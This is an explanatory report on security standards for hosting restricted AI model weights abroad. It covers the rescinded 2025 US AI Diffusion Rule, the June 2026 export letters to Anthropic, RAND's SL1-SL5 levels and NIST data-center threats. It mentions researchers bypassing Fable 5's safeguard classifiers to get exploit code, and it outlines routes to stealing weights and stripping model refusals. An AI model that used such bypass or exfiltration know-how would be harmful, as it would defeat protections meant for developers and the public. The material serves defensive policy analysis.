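# Security Standards for Hosting Restricted AI Models in Allied Tier 2 Countries

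## Which countries and models the rules covered, and what applies now

Security standards for hosting restricted AI models are the conditions a data center must meet before it may hold a copy of a model that a government or the model's developer considers too dangerous, or too useful to rivals, to spread freely. These conditions are hardest to set for countries that are friendly to the United States but not among its closest allies, such as Poland, the Czech Republic, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A US export rule of January 2025 put those countries in a middle group, informally called "Tier 2", and included the most detailed hosting standard the US government has published. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The standard is therefore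 not binding, but its text is still a useful example.

### What a host holds

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes them as parameters that make the results of some operations inside the model count for more than others. Anyone with the weights, enough suitable chips and fairly ordinary software can run the model to get answers, a process called inference. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying its weights takes about as much effort as copying any other large file.

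A theft of weights is hard to undo. The thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months, and by then the stolen copy may have been copied again. Revoking a password does not affect a file on someone else's disk. The new holder can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and no provider monitors what it does afterwards. BIS had these risks in mind in 2025. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) reports that BIS already worried about Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and thought the same tactic more dangerous with weights because a copy can be sent anywhere in the world instantly.

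People abroad can use a model without having a local copy. Someone in Warsaw can send a request to a data center in Virginia, which computes an answer and sends back text while the weights stay in Virginia. If the developer instead installs the model in a Warsaw data center, the weights are within physical reach of the site's staff, burglars and the Polish authorities. The company that operates that data center is the host. Remote customers can still misuse the model or harvest its answers, but the provider can close their accounts.

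US export law long made a similar distinction for cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS advice that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Sending the weights abroad is different because the file itself crosses the border.

### The three country groups

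In the autumn of 2024, before it had any control on model weights, BIS extended its validated end user (VEU) program to foreign data centers. A VEU is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so it can receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* presented the change as a way to get chips and other data-center equipment to trusted buyers more easily.

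The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, went much further by requiring a license to send advanced AI chips to any country and, for the first time, a license for model weights. Exceptions and quotas softened the requirement for most destinations. In the official preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS justified the controls on the grounds that advanced models might help people build chemical or biological weapons and might aid cyberattacks, foreign militaries and mass surveillance.

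The regulation, available in the law database AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists the members of what became known as Tier 1: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5" in the regulations), among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Oddly, the embargo list at the time also included Cyprus, a member of the European Union.

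All other countries were in Tier 2. Poland and the Czech Republic, both members of NATO and the EU, shared the group with Israel, Singapore and the UAE, and also with countries that US licensing officers regard as likely routes for smuggled chips. According to Gibson Dunn, Washington believed that the governments in this group had not yet adopted export controls on AI chips and computing power like those of Tier 1. Critics said the list snubbed friendly countries, and Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* cites Iceland, Israel and much of the EU and Eastern Europe. Both views can be right, because a country may be a dependable military ally and still have no law that stops a local firm from reselling its chips. But a country's tier was a poor guide to how well any particular site was guarded, so BIS also needed a security standard for individual sites.

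Tier 1 countries kept almost free access to chips, while Tier 3 countries faced a presumption that BIS would refuse exports to them. Each Tier 2 country got a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, the quota was roughly 49,000 H100s per country. Host governments that gave Washington security assurances could get up to twice that quota.

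The rules applied according to both location and where a company, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters. For model weights, headquarters mattered more than location. A Polish cloud company with a data center in Frankfurt was still a Tier 2 company there, and the Warsaw subsidiary of a Chinese group counted as Chinese.

### Which models the weight control caught

The new entry on the US control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, covered the weights of closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10²⁶ or more computational operations (roughly, single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). BIS based the threshold on training computation because it considered this a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. Gibson Dunn expected the agency to raise the threshold over time.

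The entry excluded weights that a developer had published, because US export rules do not cover published technology. It also excluded a closed model if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. A developer could work this out itself or ask BIS for a ruling.

The remaining exclusion concerned models built on published weights. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, such a model fell under the control only if its additional training exceeded a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was larger. If that open model had taken 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter would have been 10²⁵, so the limit would have been 2.5 × 10²⁵. If it had taken 2 × 10²⁶, the limit would have risen to 5 × 10²⁵.

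Because the control compared closed models with the best published model, each strong open release would have removed some closed models from it. The wording did not depend on who the publisher was, so a release by a Chinese laboratory could have removed American weights from American export control. This has some logic, because there is little point in guarding a model when an equally capable one is free to download. But a host could have spent heavily to protect a model that left the controlled category a year later.

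BIS also claimed authority over weights made abroad. If a developer anywhere trained a qualifying closed model on chips subject to US rules, the weights were subject to them too, even after fine-tuning or compression. Since nearly all advanced chips depend on US technology at some point, few closed frontier models would have fallen outside the rule. Gibson Dunn argued that BIS had made more claims of this kind than it could enforce outside the United States, and doubted that every foreign developer would learn of the rule.

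Put together, the headquarters test and the weight control gave the following results:

| Company receiving controlled weights | Location of the site | Treatment under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in Tier 1 | Tier 1 or Tier 2 | No individual license, if the site met three security paragraphs of the hosting standard |
| Headquarters in Tier 1 | Tier 3 | License needed; no exception available |
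| Headquarters in Tier 2 or Tier 3 | Anywhere | License needed, with a presumption that BIS would refuse |

An American cloud company could therefore have put a restricted model in its own data center outside Warsaw without asking BIS first. A Polish company with the same physical security and encryption could have expected BIS to refuse. To host a model without asking, a company had to pass the headquarters test and also meet the security standard.

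The security standard was Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations (the "2025 hosting standard" below), a list of 19 numbered paragraphs. Three of them applied to any site with controlled model weights, whether or not the site belonged to a validated end user (VEU): paragraph 14 on the baseline security of the building and its systems, paragraph 15 on AI-specific cybersecurity, and paragraph 18 on staff.

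### Universal and national VEU status

A company that wanted large numbers of chips for Tier 2 sites had reason to become a validated end user (VEU), and the whole standard then applied to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) split the 2024 data-center program into two kinds of approval.

Universal status was for companies headquartered in Tier 1. A single approval covered data centers in any country outside Tier 3, although the company had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new location. The company could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside Tier 1. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export regulations for this kind of requirement.

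National status covered one company in one country. Any company with headquarters outside Tier 3 could apply, so this was the route open to a Polish or Emirati firm. It capped each company at 633 million TPP per country in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 (more than 300,000). BIS intended the caps to stay about a year behind the cluster size it expected training the most advanced models to require. Under paragraph 12 of the standard, the status of a company from a Tier 2 country also depended on an arrangement between its government and the US government, and the company could lose its status if either side withdrew.

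BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) acknowledged that different companies may own the building, own the chips, and handle physical or network security. The chip owner was to apply, and had to name any other companies whose part in the operation it could not itself vouch for.

Both kinds of status allowed a company to receive chips, but neither allowed a Tier 2 company to keep controlled weights at its own site. Under paragraph 8, a VEU could store them in a Tier 2 country only at a facility that a Tier 1 company owned or operated. This plainly covers an American operator in a Polish landlord's building. Read literally, it also covers a Polish operator in an American company's building, where the Polish firm's employees would have daily access to the machines. BIS partly closed this gap by requiring an operator that did not own the chips to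 hold VEU status of the same kind. Such an operator therefore had to be a Tier 1 company under universal status, but not under national status.

### What a Tier 2 site could do with the weights

A VEU could run the model to answer customers' requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and it could rent out chips for inference. BIS committed in the text not to forbid these uses abroad unless it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

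The rules allowed fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, up to 25 percent of the operations that had gone into the original model. For a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵. For a model that had taken 4 × 10²⁶, it would have been 10²⁶, as much computation as it took to bring a new model under the control. An adapted version made at the foreign site remained a controlled item, so the host could not simply hand it to a local customer.

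Training a new model of this class at a Tier 2 site, in whole or in part, required authorization from BIS. So did renting chips in any location to a company from outside Tier 1 for such training. Gibson Dunn describes the aim as keeping the computing power for training frontier models in a handful of countries while letting their use spread.

That division makes sense as industrial policy, but it does much less to protect the model's weights, because a site that only answers requests still needs a complete, working copy. A thief gains as much from an inference site as from the training site, and the inference site may well have more customers and more outside connections.

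### From non-enforcement to rescission

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 to meet the three security paragraphs. Under this schedule, companies could have stored controlled weights in Tier 2 data centers for eight months before the sites had to meet the standard.

Neither deadline took effect. Days before the first, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The agency objected partly on diplomatic grounds. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, quotes its complaint about "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status". The older chip controls stayed in place, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explained at the time.

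The rule stayed in the regulations for the next year and a half, but BIS ignored it. BIS first tried to remove it by sending a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but withdrew that final rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, exporters were unsure which requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS had to clarify that a license requirement from 2023 still covered the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

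An interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips formally ended the earlier rules. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November, and it took effect on publication four days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what it removed: the country tiers, ECCN 4E091, the claim of jurisdiction over weights made abroad, the license exception that had let Tier 1 companies move weights to approved sites, and VEU status for data centers. Removing that VEU status also ended the autumn 2024 program, which predated the January 2025 rules. An older, general VEU program survives, but it is unrelated to hosting models.

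### What applies now

No published US rule now says how a host in a friendly country must secure model weights. The control list no longer has a separate entry for weights, and the 2025 hosting standard was a condition of approvals that no longer exist.

Some chip exports still need a license. Before November 2026, licenses were required for about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and for companies anywhere with a parent from China or another embargoed country. The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the UAE, which has an exception for preapproved companies. The former Tier 2 countries are in effect no longer treated alike, since a data center in Singapore now generally needs a license for its chips, while one in Poland or the Czech Republic generally does not.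 The location of a company's headquarters still matters, because in the five added countries a buyer with a US parent is exempt as long as the exporter files monthly reports.

A data center in any country also needs a license for its chips if it will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from the embargoed group, so in practice it has to check who its customers are. This is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. A host that meets these requirements may still protect its model weights poorly.

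BIS can attach conditions to a chip license, and these could in principle include security measures for whatever runs on the chips. The closest published example is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, which covers chip sales to China. PolicyRisk's summary, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, lists physical security checks and limits on transfers of model weights among the conditions. These terms were written for selling chips to buyers Washington distrusts rather than for an allied host protecting an American model.

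The Commerce Department can also impose requirements on individual companies. Under the November rule, BIS may require a license by informing a firm that particular chips carry too great a risk of diversion, and in June 2026 the department sent individual letters covering AI models. A letter can bind its recipient quickly, but a data center in Prague that wants to prepare for hosting cannot plan around a letter sent to another company.

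That leaves developers' own security policies and the contracts they sign with hosts. A developer can ask for more or less than BIS did, and it can copy paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 into an agreement word for word. It would then have to decide which companies to trust, read the audit reports, and act when a host falls short, all of which the 2025 rule assigned to BIS. The legal position may change soon, because the November rule is interim and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

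## Deciding whether the model needs to be hosted abroad

With no US standard in force, a developer has to decide whether to host a restricted model in an allied country. Speed is rarely a good reason to do so, because a message crosses the Atlantic and back in about a tenth of a second, and a frontier model often takes far longer than that to write its answer. Customers who ask for a local copy usually want to keep their data in the country or to be sure that nobody abroad can switch the service off. The second concern became much more urgent in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to shut down its two newest models worldwide with almost no notice.

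### Three hosting arrangements

A developer can answer foreign requests from data centers at home. It can also put the weights in a foreign data center run by a company from its own country, or hand them to a local operator. For an American developer with a Polish customer, the options compare as follows:

| Where the model runs | Who can read the weights | Who can cut off service | Whose law applies |
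|---|---|---|---|
| US data center | The developer and its cloud provider | The developer, the cloud provider and the US government; Poland can only block the connection | US law for the weights and the service; the customer must still follow EU data law |
| Polish site, US operator | The developer and the operator, plus anyone who breaks in or seizes the machines and defeats the encryption | The developer, the operator and both governments | US law for the companies and the weights; Polish and EU law for the site and the data |
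| Polish site, Polish operator | The operator, unless encryption keeps it out, and any authority that can compel it | The operator and the Polish government; the developer too, if it holds the keys | Polish and EU law for the operator; US export rules can still follow the weights |

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. Keeping hospital records at an American-run site in Warsaw would therefore satisfy a rule that they must stay in Poland, but an American court could still order the company to hand them over.

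If a Polish operator hosts the model, the developer's ability to shut it down depends almost entirely on who holds the keys that decrypt the weights. An operator with the keys can keep running the model after the developer tells it to stop. If the developer keeps the keys and releases them only to machines it has approved, it can end the service from California almost as easily as if the weights had never left the United States.

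### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so only vetted members of a defensive program called Project Glasswing could use it. Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests.

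On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a company-specific "is-informed" letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), gave no details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The shutdown may not have been total, since Techzine reported that a small group of Mythos users kept access on criteria that Anthropic did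 not explain.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, but who was right matters less to a foreign customer than the fact that a dispute over one report was enough to stop the service.

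The legal basis was also new, and it departed from BIS's older advice on cloud computing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites legal commentators who saw the letter as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains one way the government could justify this. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", and the same reasoning might cover letting a foreigner use a model. Reddie considers it unsettled whether the law supports this. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company, sued and alleged that losing access had badly hurt its Canadian teams.

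On 26 June, a second letter dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of American organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. An unnamed source told Reuters, in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions. The letter did not mention any change for Fable, according to Fortune (2026).

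Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a third letter, dated 30 June, under which a license was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic announced the same thing that day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Fable's return to foreign users but mention no further change for Mythos, which gives the mistaken impression that the controls on Mythos stayed.

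Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was restored only to the American organizations approved on 26 June, while Anthropic continued to "coordinate with the government" over its foreign partners. A foreign bank that wanted Mythos therefore gained nothing at first from the end of the license requirement.

Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, shortly before the first letter, then withdrew the offer. ENISA waited through the summer and received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which was among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, did not get 5.1 either. That month, Bloomberg reported that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities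 judged them secure. In October, Washington reversed this for British pre-release testing. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

### Whether a local copy would have kept working

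Supporters of local hosting often argue that it secures supply because nobody in Washington can turn off a model that runs in Warsaw. The June letters are a fairly direct test of this claim.

If Anthropic had installed Fable in an American company's data center outside Warsaw on the day of its release, the Polish customers would still have lost access, because they were foreign persons regardless of where the model was hosted. The letter also covered reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would have applied to weights that had already left the United States. Companies that bought Fable through the big cloud platforms also lost access because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, not the platform.

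A Polish operator would have been no better off if Anthropic had held the keys. Releasing a key to a foreign company so that it can run the model looks very much like a transfer, and few developers would risk a violation to test whether it is one.

An operator with its own keys could probably have kept the model running, because the letter was addressed to Anthropic and would not have shut down a machine in Warsaw. But the operator would have had no updates or technical help, and BIS could have sent it a letter of its own or required a license for its next chips. This is also the arrangement a developer has most reason to refuse, because a host that can ignore Washington can also ignore the developer, for instance when told to drop a customer who is using the model to hack hospitals. Whatever the choice of building or operator, protecting the ally against a cutoff means the developer loses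 control.

A place on the list of 26 June might have helped. That letter exempted named organizations together with their foreign employees, so the government was willing to let foreigners use Mythos when it knew whom they worked for. A Polish agency with a fixed, vetted group of users would have been a plausible candidate, and just as plausible if it had used the model remotely. The guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate, such as published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies, might also have helped, and would have applied equally to remote use.

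Local hosting protects against some failures. For example, a Warsaw site can keep working when an undersea cable breaks or an American data center loses power. This protection is worth having but has little to do with sovereignty.

### Allied access against fewer copies

Allies have good reason to want more than remote access that Washington can cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the defenders of power grids and banks will increasingly need frontier models because attackers will have comparable ones. They draw a parallel with GPS, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately degraded until 2000 and kept the ability to deny in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. After the June shutdown, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

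Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. This is their reply to the objection that the episode was a blunder and was over in 18 days. Events have mostly supported them. On the day of the partial relief, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the hold on British testing followed in September. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out allied safety institutes leaves everyone, including the United States, with less evidence about what the models can do.

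Local data handling is a more modest demand. For Fable, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A ministry may well not want a month of its requests stored in another country. A local site solves this only if the logs stay there too, and the developer must then do its monitoring on site or trust the operator to do it.

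The US government also wants American models used abroad. Foreign customers account for a growing share of the laboratories' revenue, and unexplained cutoffs push those customers toward rivals. The government already backs data centers overseas, including in Norway and the UAE. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, found a foreign partner in about 70 percent of the national AI projects it tracked, and four-fifths of those partners were American. It concluded that national data centers mostly shift a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. This gives the United States a reason to sell chips and cloud services abroad, but a much weaker reason to export restricted weights, because unrestricted models can serve most of the same customers.

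Fewer sites are easier to secure, because every extra copy needs guarding. Fewer sites also make safeguards easier to update, as the June episode illustrates. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, and it could apply the classifier to every user when Fable returned. If a dozen independent hosts had held copies, Anthropic would have had to get each one to install the classifier and then check that nobody had switched it off. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, a thief who copied Fable's weights from a host would have the model that Anthropic otherwise reserves for vetted users, without the classifiers.

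Concentration is also a risk. In July 2026, a group of technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued in a joint statement that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Several signatories sell chips or publish models, so they stand to gain from alternatives to closed models, but a good example of the problem had occurred in June.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

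Once an ally has its own copy of an open-weight model, one with published weights, no government can remotely withdraw it. Such a model therefore offers better continuity than any form of licensed hosting, and the decision depends on whether it is good enough for the ally's needs.

For cyber defense, the best evidence concerns Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested it that month, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. In one test, models had to produce working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In another test, fully compromising a simulated company network took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached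 step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference.

That is a real gap, but a good deal of defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which patches to install first, does not take a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running open or licensed models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would need substantial hardware, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together for Kimi K3.

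Open weights have their own political risk. In July there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which could affect allies who use them through American cloud companies. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and practice switching to them. They note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs US national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their own systems. An ally that stores a Chinese model's weights still has to worry about how the developer trained it, and anyone can remove its safeguards.

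Hosting a restricted model abroad is therefore worth the risk for fairly few jobs, those that need abilities open models lack and involve data too sensitive to send to the United States. A Polish grid operator that wanted Mythos to search its control software for unknown flaws might qualify, because attackers could use the resulting list. An American-run site in Poland would keep that list in the country. The operator would still need an open model on standby, because the site would not protect it from another letter like that of 12 June.

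## Deciding which attackers the host must withstand

A developer that hosts a model abroad has to decide which attackers the site must keep out, because locks and encryption that stop a criminal gang may only slow an intelligence service. The usual scale comes from RAND, an American research organization. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop.

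### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and collected 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. The experts estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method. RAND generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. Each level adds to the requirements of the levels below it.

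| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks on many victims at once | Multifactor login, regular software updates, an ordinary commercial cloud |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, a guarded building, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, joint approval of sensitive actions, sweeps for hidden devices, two independent layers of defense |
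| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of data in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

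SL3 is the first level that requires a host to defend against its own employees. SL2 has no program designed to catch malicious employees, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a site at that level. A developer in California will know few of the technicians at a foreign host, so SL3 is the lowest level worth considering there.

Hosts may offer a certificate as proof of their security level. RAND's list for SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest set of controls in the US government's program for approving unclassified cloud services, but only as one of dozens of items. A host could hold that approval and still have no hardware limit on how fast data can leave the building.

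In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Companies would first have to develop several of the measures, and some of the work could take years because it changes how they design data centers and how their staff use the weights. Even SL4 depended partly on confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. RAND did not yet consider that technology ready for production.

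The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Their disagreement matters to anyone buying or auditing security, because auditors cannot test a site against a real attack by a major intelligence service. A claim to have reached SL4 therefore rests on expert judgment about what would probably stop such an attack.

### Progress on SL4 and SL5 since 2024

In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached even SL3. Since then, a nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force has begun to turn the highest level into requirements for buildings and hardware. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), lists security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors.

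Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, knowledge years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. They propose a network with no outside connection, containing even more isolated enclaves for the weights. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Construction and chip design have to start well before that, because a company cannot do either at short notice.

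The draft's network is for developing, training and internally using models. It has no outside connection, so a commercial inference host could not use it to serve customers over the internet. RAND faced the same problem in 2024, when it exempted weights in production use from complete isolation and called for more research on protecting them. So there is still no published SL5 design for the kind of site a foreign customer usually wants.

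Companies do not publish which security level they have reached, as Thiergart noted in a talk, *Security*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic will not commit to this alone, because it believes that pausing while less careful developers continued could leave the world less safe. It promises instead to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it hopes will stop "most attackers' attempts" to steal weights.

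Anthropic's view of isolated networks shifted during 2026. In May it doubted they were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was testing how much this would reduce productivity. It planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. The prototype did not include equally strong physical security, but Anthropic added data-center security to its goals for July 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

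Attackers have improved too. In a September threat report covering misuse of its models since December 2025, Anthropic (2026) concluded that AI had erased much of the gap in labor and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. This is a problem for RAND's scale, which sorts attackers largely by their resources. A criminal group that a developer would have put at SL3 in 2024 may now be capable of some attacks that SL4 is meant to stop, so a threat assessment from that year needs redoing.

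### Threats inside the data center

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), draft SP 800-239, has a more current list of threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the draft for public comment in July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson found no established standards specifically for AI data center security and intend the draft as groundwork for future guidelines.

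Many of the threats arise because customers, or tenants, often share machines. One tenant may break out of its assigned software environment into the underlying server. A chip that does not properly clear its memory after a job can also expose data from that job to the next tenant. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect its weights, and the operator has to protect its machines from harmful code. At a foreign site, these three parties may also answer to different governments. A developer can avoid much of the problem by requiring that no other tenant use the machines that hold its weights.

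Insiders include employees, contractors, administrators and AI agents, which can act on a system with little supervision. Firmware, the low-level software built into hardware, is harder to inspect than other software. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or update its firmware remotely. An attacker who takes over this controller may bypass the operating system's defenses and keep access even after the host reinstalls the server's software.

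Harmful code can also arrive in what the host buys or downloads. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious component into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. A host that installs compromised software in the usual way may let the attacker in without a break-in.

Guo and Tomlinson discuss connections between data centers mainly as a risk when training one model at several sites, since attackers can intercept traffic on long-distance links. An inference site does not need to exchange data constantly with other sites, but it still has to receive new model versions and may send security logs home. Customers can also attack it through ordinary requests, either by collecting a model's answers in bulk and training an imitation on them (distillation) or by flooding the service with computationally demanding requests until it slows or stops.

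The draft leaves the building, its power and cooling, and its personnel to other work, but these are the parts of the threat assessment that change most when the model is hosted abroad.

### What changes when the site is abroad

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign intelligence service trying to copy weights in secret. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. Such a government can order the operator to cooperate or send police to remove the servers. Extra guards do not help much, because guards at a Warsaw data center, for example, would presumably let the Polish police in.

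Even a friendly host government might end up with the weights. Prosecutors investigating one customer might seize a server for its logs and get a copy of the weights stored on it. A higher security level does not solve this problem, although encryption can keep the weights on a seized server unreadable if the government cannot get the keys. A legal promise from the host state can make seizure less likely, but the developer should still plan for seizure in case the promise fails.

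Local employees are also easier for the host state to pressure. The attack methods RAND lists include bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate and using leverage over the whole organization. A government can threaten an employee's relatives or delay the operator's building permit, and the developer may never hear about it. An American technician posted to the site has less reason to fear for relatives at home, but the host state still controls the technician's visa.

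Third countries' spies may also operate more freely in the host country than in the developer's own. The developer relies on its own country's counterintelligence service to watch foreign agents at home, but on the host's service abroad. Little is public about how good that service is or which foreign agencies it struggles to contain. A developer should ask both governments for a threat briefing before it chooses a site, since alliance membership is a weak substitute for that information.

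### The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf

The risk of an enemy bombing a commercial data center became a practical concern on 1 March 2026. Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The attacks followed a major US and Israeli assault on Iran.

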